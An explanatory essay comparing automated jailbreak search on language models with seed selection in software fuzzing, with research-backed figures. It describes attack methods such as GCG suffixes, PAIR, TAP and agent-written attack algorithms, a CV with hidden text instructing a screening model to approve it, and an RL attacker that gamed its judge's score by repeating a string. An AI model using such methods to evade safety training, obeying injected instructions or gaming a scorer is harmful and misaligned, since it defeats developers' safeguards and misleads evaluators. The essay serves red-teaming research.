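# What human-written attacks add to automated jailbreak search

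## The parts that jailbreak search and software fuzzing share

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Users look for wordings that get round the refusal. People used to write these attacks by hand, but programs now do much of this work and can try thousands of attacks in an hour. This raises the question of what human-written attacks are still useful for.

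Software testers have faced a similar question for years in fuzzing, which means testing software by running it on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other faults. A fuzzer usually starts from example files that people supply, and researchers have measured how much those files matter. Their results can apply to jailbreak search only as far as the two kinds of search work alike.

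A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), similarly defines it as an attack by the system's main user to get round restrictions on the model's output. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides an instruction in material the model reads, such as a web page or email, to divert the model from its user's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. This can work because a model has no built-in division between data and instructions and predicts the next piece of text from everything it is given, including the CV.

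Red teaming is attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its failures. People, programs or a mixture of the two carry out the attacks, which include jailbreaks and prompt injections.

### One turn of a fuzzer

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef et al., 2018) describes most modern fuzzers as one short loop. One of the programs it tests is gif2png, which converts GIF images to PNG. The tester supplies a few GIF files, called seeds, which form the seed pool. The fuzzer chooses one and mutates it, for example by flipping a bit or inserting a random value, then runs gif2png on the altered file. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the file as evidence of a bug. If the program survives but does something new, such as taking a branch that no earlier file triggered, the altered file joins the pool and may be mutated again in a later round. The loop runs until it reaches a goal or runs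 out of time.

A fuzzer keeps the files that triggered new behavior, so small changes can add up. If a bug needs two odd features in the same file, one mutation may be very unlikely to produce both, but a fuzzer that has already kept a file with one of them may add the other fairly easily.

A fuzzer that observes more can learn more from a harmless run. A black-box fuzzer detects only whether the program crashed. A gray-box fuzzer also records which branches the program took, and a white-box fuzzer analyses the code itself, which takes more computation per run. Every fuzzer also needs a way to tell a fault from normal behaviour. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) calls this the bug oracle and defines it as a program that determines whether a run violates a specific security policy. Somebody has to choose that policy, even if it is only that the program must not crash.

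### The same loop around a language model

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe attacks on language models as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them by the model's response, selects the promising ones, and updates whatever it will draw on in the next round. The team used attacks of this form to break twelve published defences.

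Jailbreak search closely matches fuzzing. Proposing corresponds to choosing and mutating an input, scoring to running it and judging the result, and selecting to deciding whether to keep it. Updating can go further in jailbreak search than it normally does in fuzzing. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, point out that most fuzzers keep the same mutation rules even as their stored information changes. Some attackers on language models, however, rewrite their own rules during the search.

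Xu and colleagues also give a notation for both cases, and they list language models among its applications. A search generates its next input using a rule, *x*ₜ₊₁ = *R*(*x*ₜ, *G*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the current input and *G*ₜ is the search's memory, including its seed pool. The target returns a behaviour *g*(*x*ₜ), which counts as a failure if it is in a set *B*.

People can run this loop too. Nasr and colleagues describe a human attacker as writing a prompt, reading the response, keeping the best attempt and thinking about what to try next. More than 500 people did this in a competition the team ran.

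Automated attackers differ mostly in how they propose.

Gradient-based search works on tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a short suffix to a harmful request and swaps the suffix's tokens to make a chosen reply more likely. It minimises −Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | prompt, suffix, *t*₁…*t*ᵢ₋₁), where the *t*ᵢ are the tokens of that reply, and uses the model's internal gradients to estimate which swaps will help. It therefore needs a model whose weights the attacker has. It also takes many queries. For a 20-token suffix, Nasr and colleagues give 500 steps of 512 queries each, or about a quarter of a million in total.

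A second language model can propose the prompts instead. In PAIR, the attacker model repeatedly rewrites the prompt in response to the target's refusals. TAP builds a tree of such rewrites and prunes the weak branches. Both produce readable text and need no access to the target's internals.

Evolutionary search maintains a population of candidates, mutates some, and keeps the better ones. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a language model does the mutating, and the program stores the best candidates in a grid sorted by length and diversity so that one successful style can't displace the rest. Some tools in this family adopt nearly all of fuzzing's design, and GPTFuzzer was among the earliest. *TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), for example, mutates the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation. It starts with default templates as seeds,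 mutates them with five hand-designed rules, and uses a small rule-based judge as the oracle.

With reinforcement learning, the attacker is a model trained to get better at attacking. Nasr and colleagues gave theirs five tries per session, showing it the target's output and a score after each try, and ran 32 sessions for each test case. They then adjusted the attacker's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

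In the newest kind of search, a language model writes the attack algorithm. *Claudini* (2026) contrasts this with PAIR and TAP, in which the model is itself the attacker. In *Claudini*, a coding agent gets a library of more than 30 published methods and a fixed computing budget, then repeatedly proposes and tests new methods. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, the best resulting algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 harmful queries held back from the search, compared with 48% for the best existing method. *AutoRISE* (2026) has a similar design, in which an agent edits one program containing the whole attack strategy and keeps or reverts each edit according to the score.

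### What people put in

A person can contribute four things to such a search. The first is a finished prompt, which serves as a starting input, *x*₀ in the notation above. The second is a tactic, the general idea behind an attack, which many prompts can share. NIST's list of known tactics includes role-play and translating a request into a language that safety training barely covered. The third is the attack algorithm, the rule *R*. The fourth is the definition of failure that the search needs, which sets the boundary of *B*.

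Most methods called "automated" already contain several of these. Nasr and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning attacker the method section of the paper describing each defence it faced. A language model drafted the instructions for their evolutionary mutator, and a person then edited them. Those instructions include a persona, tips and rules. Even GCG, whose output can look like random characters, contains human ideas. It often tries to force the model to begin its reply with an agreeable opening, and NIST lists asking for such an opening as a manual tactic called prefix injection. GCG turns that tactic into a loss function. The agents in *Claudini* did much worse without their library of human-designed methods.

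Human-written attacks probably also contribute through the attacker model's training data, though nobody can measure this contribution well. That data covers a large part of the internet, very likely including jailbreaks people have published and discussions of why they work.

An experiment labelled "human against automated" usually compares two mixtures of human and automated work. A search might gain nothing from a file of old jailbreaks but still depend heavily on a human-written tactic in its instructions, and an experiment that removes only the file wouldn't detect this.

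### Where a model is unlike a program

gif2png will nearly always do the same thing when run twice on the same file, but a language model may not, because it usually picks each token partly by chance. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance is involved. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random-number settings. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew different verdicts across the 20 runs, such as a refusal in one and a partial or full answer in another. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely token, 5% to 12% of verdicts changed, which Larsen attributes to rounding in the hardware and noise in the judge. These percentages may not carry over to jailbreaks on the largest models, because the requests were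 plain ones without jailbreaks, and copyright requests were by far the least stable.

Chance affects fuzzing too. On one program, Klees and colleagues saw a single run of the popular fuzzer AFL find just over 1,200 crashing inputs, when the median of 30 runs was 400. This randomness comes from the fuzzer's choices, so a developer can normally reproduce a crash by running the same file again. With a language model, the target's responses are random as well, so a search that tries each prompt once will keep some that worked by luck and discard others that would have worked on the next attempt. Repeating every trial fixes this but uses a large part of the budget.

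A language model also lacks an obvious equivalent of code coverage, the measure of how much of a program the inputs have exercised. Different inputs to a conventional program take different branches, but a language model puts nearly every input through the same arithmetic, so counting the code it has run is of little use. Researchers have tried counting active neurons instead. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five such measures by adding harmless prompts to sets of harmful ones. Average coverage rose by 21.56% on one benchmark and 43.26% on another, so these measures can count a jailbreak test as improved when only everyday requests have been added.

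Wei and colleagues propose a replacement. They feed a model 100 known harmful prompts, find the 64 main directions in which its internal activity varies, and measure how much of that smaller space a test set reaches. With this measure, adding harmless prompts raised average coverage by only 0.76% on the first benchmark. The method needs access to the model's internals. Because the directions come from known harmful prompts, it might also miss a failure unlike any of them.

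Coverage is an imperfect guide for ordinary software too. Xu and colleagues ran nine fuzzers on 18 sets of test programs for 72 hours each, and found that coverage stayed largely flat while measures of bug-finding kept changing. This is evidence against using coverage to rank finished runs. Fuzzers also use coverage to select which non-crashing inputs to keep, and the lack of such a measure in jailbreak search is a bigger problem for this purpose than for ranking runs.

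The remaining difference is that fuzzing can look for crashes, which are easy to detect and clearly show that something went wrong. They don't show how many things went wrong, though. Klees and colleagues found that nine fixes accounted for 57,142 crashing inputs that a standard method had counted as distinct. Whether a jailbreak worked is a matter of judgement, because the model may give half an answer, or a confident but useless one. When Larsen had two different models judge Llama 3.1 8B's responses, verdicts changed for 32% of requests under one judge and 27.3% under the other.

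The judge in a jailbreak search also has to give partial credit. Nasr and colleagues argue that if the judge answers only yes or no, the attacker can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and the search becomes close to random. They had a separate model grade attempts from 1 to 10. But an attacker can learn to raise a graded score without improving its attack. In one of their reinforcement-learning runs, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, and the increase reflected only a known habit of language models.

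A successful prompt injection is closer to a software crash because a test environment can check whether it happened, for example by looking up whether an AI agent sent the attacker's email. But the automatic check in Nasr and colleagues' competition was sometimes wrong, and the organisers brought in human judges to hear appeals.

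## What makes a failure reachable from a starting input

Measuring what a seed adds to a search requires knowing what the search would have found without it. That depends on how long the search may run, because a search that could run forever would find almost anything. Researchers studying how language models leak their training data have faced the same problem. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) call a passage extractable only relative to the number of queries a user may send and the probability that the passage appears at least once across that many queries.

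The same approach works for jailbreaks. A failure is reachable if a given search, starting from given seeds, finds it with at least a stated probability within a stated budget. Suppose each trial from a seed produces the failure with probability *p*. All *n* trials miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the search succeeds with probability

*Q*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each trial independently finds the failure with probability *p*, the search needs at least log(1 − *q*) / log(1 − *p*) trials to succeed with probability *q*. For a 95% chance and a small *p*, that is about 3/*p*. Finding a failure that turns up once in a hundred trials takes about 300 trials, and finding a one-in-a-million failure takes about three million.

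Hayes and colleagues tested the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 training passages, and the observed frequencies matched it. They deliberately don't recommend values for *n* and the probability, because a leaked phone number matters more than a leaked stock phrase. They suggest basing *n* on how many queries an attacker could afford, and note that a developer could limit queries.

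Repetition alone can make a failure reachable. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small older model, without any jailbreak. A judge model rated how specific and convincing the answers were. It counted no successes when Llama answered each request once, but at least one success for half of the requests when Llama answered each 100 times. Some of these successes may be the judge's mistakes, because the chance of at least one mistake also grows with the number of answers. A judge that wrongly passed 0.7% of responses would pass at least one out of 100 about half the time.

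### When the trials are not alike

The formula assumes that *p* is constant and that one trial's result doesn't affect the next. Independent random variations of one request come close to meeting these assumptions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined data from an attack of this kind in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The data covered 159 harmful requests and several models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts.

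Putting an average *p* into the formula overestimates the success rate when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed in 10% of trials on one request and 0.01% on another. The average *p* is about 5%, which would give a 99% success rate after 100 trials. The true average is about 50%, because the easy request will almost certainly have been broken and the hard one almost certainly won't. Schaeffer and colleagues found that in most of the models, a few very hard requests slow the rise in average success to a power law, with the share of unbroken requests shrinking roughly as *n*⁻ᵇ for some constant *b*. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the exact power law and argues that the exponent drifts as *n* grows. The two papers differ on how difficulty varies between requests, but both treat repeated attempts at a single request as independent trials.

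Feedback is a bigger problem for the formula because it can change *p* during the search. A fuzzer that keeps promising inputs, or an attacker model that reads each refusal before trying again, is designed to raise *p* as it runs. *Q*(*n*) then becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where *p*ₜ is the chance that trial *t* succeeds after all the earlier ones have missed. This version is exact, but a tester rarely knows the *p*ₜ. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which treats fuzzing as a statistical problem like counting species, found that the changing probabilities distorted its estimates most at the start of a run and less as discoveries slowed. A constant *p* is therefore a fair approximation for a search that has nearly stalled, but it may be much too pessimistic for one that has just begun.

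### A four-byte code

Software offers a simple example of how much feedback and seeds can matter. Suppose a program reaches a bug only if four input bytes match a fixed code. Four bytes can take 256⁴ values, so a fuzzer that guesses all four at random needs about 4.3 billion trials on average. Coverage feedback doesn't help if the program compares all four bytes at once, because a guess with three correct bytes takes the same branch as a guess with none.

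*Make AFL-fuzzing wide constants more viable with another llvm pass* (lukas..., 2016), a post on the mailing list of the fuzzer AFL, suggests fixing this by rewriting the program so that it compares the code in smaller pieces. If it compares one byte at a time, each correct byte opens a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. Each byte takes 256 trials on average, so the whole four-byte code takes 1,024.

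That figure applies only if the fuzzer always picks the right byte to change next. The course notes *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing* describe a fuzzer that also picks the position at random. It makes the right change about once in 4 × 256 trials, so the four steps take about 4,096 trials, or more if it also mutates older inputs in its pool. Blind guessing would still take about a million times as many trials.

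A seed that already contains the code passes the check the first time the program reads it, so no trials are needed to find the code. The person who supplies the seed needn't know that the code exists. For example, many file formats begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, and any genuine file in the format contains it.

Better search methods have reduced the advantage of such seeds. *ROSA* (2025), which uses fuzzing to look for backdoors such as hard-coded passwords, notes that older versions of AFL++ (a successor to AFL) struggled with checks of this kind. Newer fuzzers get past them much more efficiently by splitting the comparison or tracking which input bytes it uses. Other obstacles remain even with a good seed. *WEIZZ* (2019) gives the example of checksums, numbers that a program calculates from a file to check that it hasn't changed. A valid file starts with the right checksum, but after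 almost any mutation the checksum no longer matches.

### Adding reach or saving time

Now suppose that a failure has a one-in-a-million chance per trial from seed A and a one-in-a-thousand chance from seed B. The formula gives these chances of finding it:

| Trials | From seed A | From seed B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | nearly 100% |

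With 10,000 trials, a team that has only seed A will almost certainly miss the failure, while a team with seed B will almost certainly find it. With 10 million trials, both teams find it, and seed B saves the second team about a million trials on average. If "reachable" means a 95% chance of finding the failure, seed B makes it reachable for searches of between about 3,000 and 3 million trials. Neither seed gives a 95% chance in shorter searches, and seed B only saves time in longer ones.

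A claim that human-written attacks expose failures automated search can't reach is incomplete unless it states the search budget. Comparing seeded and unseeded search at one budget can show a difference in reach only at that budget. To find out whether the difference lasts, researchers would have to run the unseeded search much longer.

The time each trial takes also matters. A fuzzer that runs 1,000 inputs a second can try 10 million in under three hours. The same number of queries to a language model would take nearly four months at one response per second, though an attacker with money can send many at once. With GCG's quarter of a million queries per suffix, a search from seed A would have only a 23% chance of success. A seed that saves a fuzzer only a few hours could therefore determine whether a jailbreak search finds anything.

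### The argument for human seeds

The case for giving human-written attacks to an automated search can be set out in four premises:

1. An automated search mostly finds failures near its seeds.
2. Only very unlikely steps lead from those seeds to some other failures.
3. People start from different places, which make some of those failures easier to reach.
4. Real attackers would start from those places too.

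If the first three premises are true, human-written seeds let the search reach more failures within its budget. The premise about real attackers is meant to show that these extra failures matter outside the laboratory.

A failure is near a starting input if the search is likely to make the steps between them. Similar wording can't define nearness here, because a language model can rewrite a whole prompt in one step. One test is to run the same search from two very different sets of seeds. If the two runs find increasingly similar failures as the budget grows, the search isn't limited to failures near its seeds. Böhme and Falk (2020) noticed in *Fuzzing* that, on many programs, a fuzzer started from the project's own seed files soon almost stopped covering anything new. It may have been stuck near those files, or the files may already have covered most of what it could reach. Starting again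 from different files would help to tell which.

The four-byte code shows that very unlikely steps exist in software. To look for them in jailbreaks, a tester could take a known human attack and rebuild it from a plain request, one ingredient at a time. At each stage, the tester would measure how often the search makes the next addition and whether the judge's score rises. Suppose an attack needs three ingredients and the search adds each with a chance of one in a hundred. If the score stays flat until all three are present, the search has to add them all at once, which has a one-in-a-million chance. If the score rises with each ingredient, the search can keep its progress and needs about 300 trials on average. Whether this premise holds may therefore depend as much on the judge as on the target model.

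Researchers can't easily tell whether people start from different prompts than the attacker model does, because the model was probably trained on many published jailbreaks. They could run the model without seeds and count how often it produces tactics that people use. Tactics that people invented after the model's training data ends would give the cleanest comparison. Even unusual human prompts help only if they make the search more likely to find a failure that an unseeded search would miss.

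*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a test can miss failures that appear after release: real queries may differ in kind from the test queries, or there may be far more of them. A larger automated search helps with the second problem, and human seeds could help with the first, but only if the people who write them resemble the people who misuse the model. Records of actual misuse would be the best evidence of how attackers work. If they showed that most attackers run public tools with the default settings, a tester could copy those starting points without asking anyone to write a prompt.

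### "A language model can write anything"

One objection is that a language model can in principle produce any text. Automated search could then reach every attack a person might write, and human seeds would only save time.

The claim that a model gives every text some probability is literally false for many models as people run them. A common setting restricts each step to, say, the 40 most likely tokens, so any text that needs a less likely token has probability zero. Without that restriction, every text has some probability, but it may be too small to matter. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) considers a passage that a model produces with probability 10⁻²¹. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

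This reply oversimplifies a little, because Cooper and colleagues calculate the chance of producing one exact passage, while an attacker can use any wording that works. If a trillion wordings of an attack would work and each had probability 10⁻²¹, the chance of producing one of them would be one in a billion per trial. Three billion trials would then probably be enough, which is a lot but not an absurd number. The relevant *p* is the probability of producing any working attack, and nobody can work that out from the probability of a single text.

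The prompt also matters a lot. Cooper and colleagues note that capable models will repeat a passage when the prompt contains it and asks for a copy, whether or not the passage was in their training data. So a text that is practically impossible to get from one prompt can be almost certain from another. The search method matters too. They cite a way of generating text that recovers some very unlikely passages with roughly the compute needed for 20 ordinary samples.

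A more modest version of the objection is harder to answer. An attacker model trained on much of the internet may already assign a reasonable probability to most human tactics. This is very likely true of familiar tactics such as role-play, so a human example of one would probably save only a little time. Whether it is also true of tactics that nobody has written about is an open question.

### What more computing power buys

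If a team can make up for a poor seed with more trials, it needs to know how quickly extra trials stop helping. Böhme and Falk measured this for software. They ran the fuzzer LibFuzzer for six hours on 263 open-source programs, removing the seed files so that it had something left to discover. They also ran LibFuzzer on 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, and another fuzzer, AFL, on six large programs for at least four days each. The experiments used more than four years of processor time in total.

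Böhme and Falk found that each new discovery required exponentially more machines. Each doubling of the machines raised the number of additional bugs by roughly the same amount. Code coverage grew at a similar rate or more slowly. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that has stopped finding bugs on 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million and finds five more. Once it has fixed those, an attacker using the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five.

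Finding known bugs again was cheap. By their calculation, 512 machines could repeat one machine's six hours of discoveries in under a minute.

However, Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines. They divided the times recorded in single runs by the number of machines, as if the machines shared every useful input instantly. Dividing six hours by 512 gives 42 seconds, so the result about known bugs follows largely from the method. The finding that new bugs require exponentially more machines is better supported because it depends on how discoveries slowed in real runs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a separate seven-day experiment in which coverage also grew logarithmically.

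Real machines might do worse or better than simulated ones. In a small trial by Böhme and Falk, 32 fuzzers that didn't share their inputs gained little from coverage feedback. But *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that a well-coordinated group of fuzzers can speed up by a factor larger than the number of machines, and suggests that this might undermine the law. The result challenges the claim about known bugs more directly, because a new bug could still need many times more inputs even if the machines produced them more efficiently.

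The formula for a single failure helps to explain why finding linearly more bugs takes exponentially more trials. The chance of finding a bug stays near zero while the number of trials, *n*, is well below 1/*p*, then rises to nearly one over a fairly short range. Doubling the number of trials reveals bugs about half as likely. If there are roughly as many bugs at each level of difficulty, every doubling adds about the same number. Böhme and Falk got this pattern in a simulation with 1,000 bugs whose probabilities spanned many powers of two. They note that it fails if only one bug is left or if all the bugs are equally likely.

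Searches don't always slow down smoothly either. Coverage of libxml2, a library that reads XML files, rose unexpectedly late in the run. When Böhme and Falk extended that run to three months, they saw two phases of steady logarithmic growth. The fuzzer may have got past something like the four-byte code and reached new parts of the library. A team therefore can't be sure that a search has finished when it levels off.

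Jailbreak searches probably face similarly diminishing returns, although the evidence is less direct. Under the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues describe, halving the share of unbroken requests takes 2^(1/*b*) times as many attempts, or about ten times as many if *b* were 0.3. Biroli's drifting exponent would make large searches somewhat more productive than a fixed power law predicts. But both papers count harmful requests that eventually got an answer, not new kinds of attack.

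The extra computing power needed to make up for a poor seed therefore depends on how much a team has already used. In the example above, starting from Seed B helps find that one failure as much as a thousandfold increase in computing power would, or about ten doublings. If a team has used only 1,000 queries, that increase takes it to about a million, which may cost less than a few days of an expert's time. If it has already used 10 million, the same increase takes it to about 10 billion. Human seeds should become more valuable as an automated search approaches a plateau, provided they lead to something the search hasn't found.

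A better search method could bring the same gain. Böhme and Falk's law applies to a fuzzer that stays the same, and they quote the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann's reply that better mutations and feedback can cut the effort needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. An expert might spend those days more usefully improving the search than writing prompts for it.

The exponential growth in the computing power a search needs partly helps defenders. If a company has fixed everything its own search could find, an attacker who runs the same search on twice as many machines should find little more. But this holds only while the attacker uses a similar method and similar seeds. An attacker who happens to start from seed B gets the same benefit as having a thousand times more computing power.

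## What software fuzzing shows about starting inputs

The thousandfold gap between seed A and seed B was an invented example. Fuzzing researchers have measured real gaps by running the same fuzzer on the same program from different seeds. Some of these gaps are very large, but the seed a person would expect to do best doesn't always do so.

For years most fuzzing researchers paid little attention to the choice of seeds. Klees and colleagues surveyed 32 fuzzing papers from 2012 to 2018. Ten used non-empty seeds, but it was unclear whether these were valid files, and nine assumed valid files but gave no source for them. *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing* (Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28 later papers. Three still didn't report their seeds, and eight used an empty file.

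### An empty file can beat a real one

Klees and colleagues ran the fuzzer AFL, a variant called AFLFast with a different rule for choosing the next seed to mutate, and AFL with its coverage feedback switched off. They started each from either an empty file or one valid file they had generated. For the video program FFmpeg, the valid file was a clip of random frames and sound. For nm and objdump, which inspect compiled programs, it was a compiled "hello world". For cxxfilt, which decodes names in C++ programs, it was 16 random characters. The table gives the median number of crashing inputs after 24 hours.

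| Program | Fuzzer | From an empty file | From one generated file |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | AFL, no coverage feedback | 0 | 5,000 |
| FFmpeg | AFL | 382.5 | 102 |
| FFmpeg | AFLFast | 369.5 | 129 |
| nm | AFL | 448 | 23 |
| nm | AFLFast | 1,239 | 24 |
| objdump | AFL | 6.5 | 5 |
| objdump | AFLFast | 29 | 6 |
| cxxfilt | AFL | 540.5 | 572.5 |
| cxxfilt | AFLFast | 1,400 | 1,364 |

On FFmpeg, ordinary AFL did almost four times better starting from an empty file than from a valid video, while AFL without coverage feedback found nothing from the empty file. This is probably because coverage feedback lets AFL build up a video-like file piece by piece, and without it AFL needs a valid file to start from. The 5,000 figure probably includes many more duplicates than the others, because AFL identifies duplicate crashes by comparing their coverage, which the version without feedback didn't record.

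Results also varied between valid files. AFL and AFLFast each found around 100 crashing inputs when started from the generated video, but fewer than five when started from one real video from FFmpeg's sample collection. The seed also affected how the two fuzzers compared. On nm, AFLFast found nearly three times as many crashing inputs as AFL from the empty file, but practically the same number from the compiled program.

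All of these figures count crashing inputs, and one bug can produce hundreds of them. The figures are therefore good evidence that seeds change what a fuzzer does, but weaker evidence that starting from an empty file finds more bugs.

### Cutting a large pool down

Testers can often download thousands of files to use as starting inputs. Isosceles' *How to Build a Fuzzing Corpus* describes how a team at Google took, for example, every PDF from a day's crawl of the web, ran each one through the program being tested, and kept it only if it triggered code that no earlier file had.

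Most of the files had to be discarded because large collections contain many redundant ones. Google's public fuzzing service held 62,726 seeds for Suricata, a program that monitors network traffic. Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues found that about half were exact copies of others. Then afl-cmin, a tool included with AFL, cut the pool to 145 seeds.

Choosing which seeds to keep is a version of the set-cover problem. Each seed *i* covers a set *S*ᵢ of branches, and together the seeds cover a set *U*. The task is to find the smallest group of seeds that still covers all of *U*. Suppose a tester has four seeds and the program has six branches of interest:

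| Seed | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| 3 | | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| 4 | | | | | ✓ | |

The usual shortcut is a greedy method that, at each step, takes the seed that adds the most new branches. Here it starts with seed 1, which covers four. No single seed covers both remaining branches, e and f, so the method ends up with three seeds, even though seeds 2 and 3 together cover every branch. The Google team's method depends on the order of the files. It would keep only seeds 2 and 3 if they came first, and all three seeds if seed 1 came first.

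Set cover is NP-complete, so most tools use a greedy approximation. Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues found exact answers in under two and a half minutes on average by passing the problem to an existing solver. This improved only slightly on the greedy tool Minset, which kept about five more seeds than necessary on average. A tool's rule for which files count as different has a much larger effect on how many it keeps. afl-cmin also records roughly how many times a file takes each branch, so it treats more files as distinct. From 99,986 PDFs, it kept 2,273 for the program Poppler, compared with 237 for Minset and 222 for the exact method.

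Minset came out of an early large experiment in which Rebert, Cha and colleagues (*Optimizing Seed Selection for Fuzzing*, 2014) tested six algorithms for choosing seeds. They used more than 650 processor-days and found 240 bugs in eight applications. The choice of algorithm could greatly increase the number of bugs found. The unweighted form of Minset cut the pool most but came second in bugs found, as Qian, Fang and colleagues note (*Peeling Off the Cocoon*, 2026). According to Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues, the most bugs came from a method based on the fuzzing tool Peach, which doesn't compute a smallest cover.

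Rebert and colleagues also warn that Peach's seed selection method may be no better than random selection. This is hard to reconcile with a first-place ranking unless random selection also did well or the results varied a lot between programs. They also used a black-box fuzzer, so the results may not apply to fuzzers that use coverage feedback.

### Full, reduced and near-empty pools

Herrera, Friedlander and colleagues (2019), in *Corpus Distillation for Effective Fuzzing*, an earlier version of the 2021 study, ran the same comparison with AFL. They crawled the web for 72 hours per file type and kept 944,375 files in 13 formats after removing duplicates and very large files. They fuzzed from the full collection, from pools reduced by three different tools, and from a near-empty file. They ran thirty 18-hour trials for each combination of program and pool, and the whole experiment took over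 34 years of processor time.

On six widely used programs and libraries they found 33 bugs, sorting the crashes by hand so that each bug counted once. Four of the bugs, in the audio program SoX, could appear with both MP3 and WAV files. Counting those separately gives 37 possible finds:

| Starting pool | Finds out of 37 |
|---|---|
| Full collection | 16 |
| Reduced by afl-cmin | 30 |
| Reduced by Minset | 31 |
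| Reduced by MoonLight, the team's own tool | 32 |
| Near-empty file | 19 |

The reduced pools clearly did best, and the full collection did worst even though it contained every seed in them. One reason is that a large pool can take too long to run. In the 2021 experiments on guetzli, a program that compresses JPEG images, the full pool held 120,000 files. AFL ran 0.84 files a second, or about 54,000 in 18 hours, so it couldn't try every seed once, let alone mutate any. It found the bug from every reduced pool. For FreeType, which reads fonts, the full collection had only 466 files and did about as well as the reduced pools.

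No single pool led to all 33 bugs, and the team concluded that Minset and MoonLight each had strengths of their own. The evidence for that is weak, because two of the three bugs found from only one pool appeared in just one trial out of thirty. A bug with a one-in-thirty chance per trial will be missed in all thirty trials about 36% of the time, so another pool could easily have missed it by chance. In the 2021 version, which added more programs and the newer fuzzer AFL++, the team found no statistically significant difference between the reduction tools.

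Luck doesn't explain the near-empty file's results. One SoX bug appeared in 25 of 30 trials that started from the near-empty file, and in at most four from any other pool. A bug in libtiff, which reads TIFF images, appeared in 11 trials from the near-empty file, but never from the full collection or Minset's pool. Triggering it requires a list of image directories that loops back on itself. The researchers suspect that mutating a real TIFF usually breaks its existing list, so the program rejects the file. When the seed had no list, they suspect, AFL could build a malformed one from scratch.

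In the 2021 experiments, however, the near-empty seed was the pool most likely to miss a bug, although it was the fastest or joint fastest for 21 of the 41 bugs it led to. On average, AFL covered about half as much code from it as from the other pools. The gap was widest for complicated formats. On Poppler, AFL covered about 1.5% of the code from a near-empty PDF and 41% from the reduced pools. Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues therefore recommend a separate short run from an empty seed to find shallow bugs, but advise against relying on one for large-scale fuzzing.

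Two other bugs in Poppler are the best evidence that a pool of starting inputs can help a fuzzer find bugs it would otherwise miss, as well as find bugs faster. An earlier evaluation of seven fuzzers had found neither, despite using over 200,000 processor-hours across the same collection of test programs. AFL found both within 18-hour trials, but only when it started from the reduced pools, and not in most trials.

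### One good seed or many different ones

A seed is good for finding a particular bug if it is near that bug, and a pool is diverse if its seeds are near many different bugs. A single seed can work better than a pool on one program and worse on another. Google's developers supplied one seed for each of two programs in a test suite, choosing seeds that would lead to known bugs within a few hours. For a JSON reader, the supplied seed was 14 bytes long, and in the 2019 experiment AFL found the bug from it in all thirty trials, after about four minutes on average. From the reduced pools, it found the bug in one or two trials. For libarchive, which unpacks compressed files, AFL never found the bug from the supplied seed but always found it from the reduced pools.

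The JSON seed was so effective because the people who chose it knew about the bug. A tester looking for unknown bugs can't choose seeds that way, but using a diverse pool gives some protection against a poor choice.

A large pool can still lack diversity. The 2021 experiments included the part of PHP that reads EXIF data, the camera details stored inside a photo. The crawl supplied 120,000 JPEGs, but their EXIF data varied so little that every reduction tool kept just two. The fuzzers triggered three bugs in that code. They triggered two of these only when they started from the 60 files that came with the benchmark, and AFL did so without mutating any files. Those 60 files included PHP's regression tests, which developers save after fixing a bug to check that it hasn't come back. The result is a poor guide to what human-made files contribute, because people had already found those bugs and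 saved the inputs that cause them.

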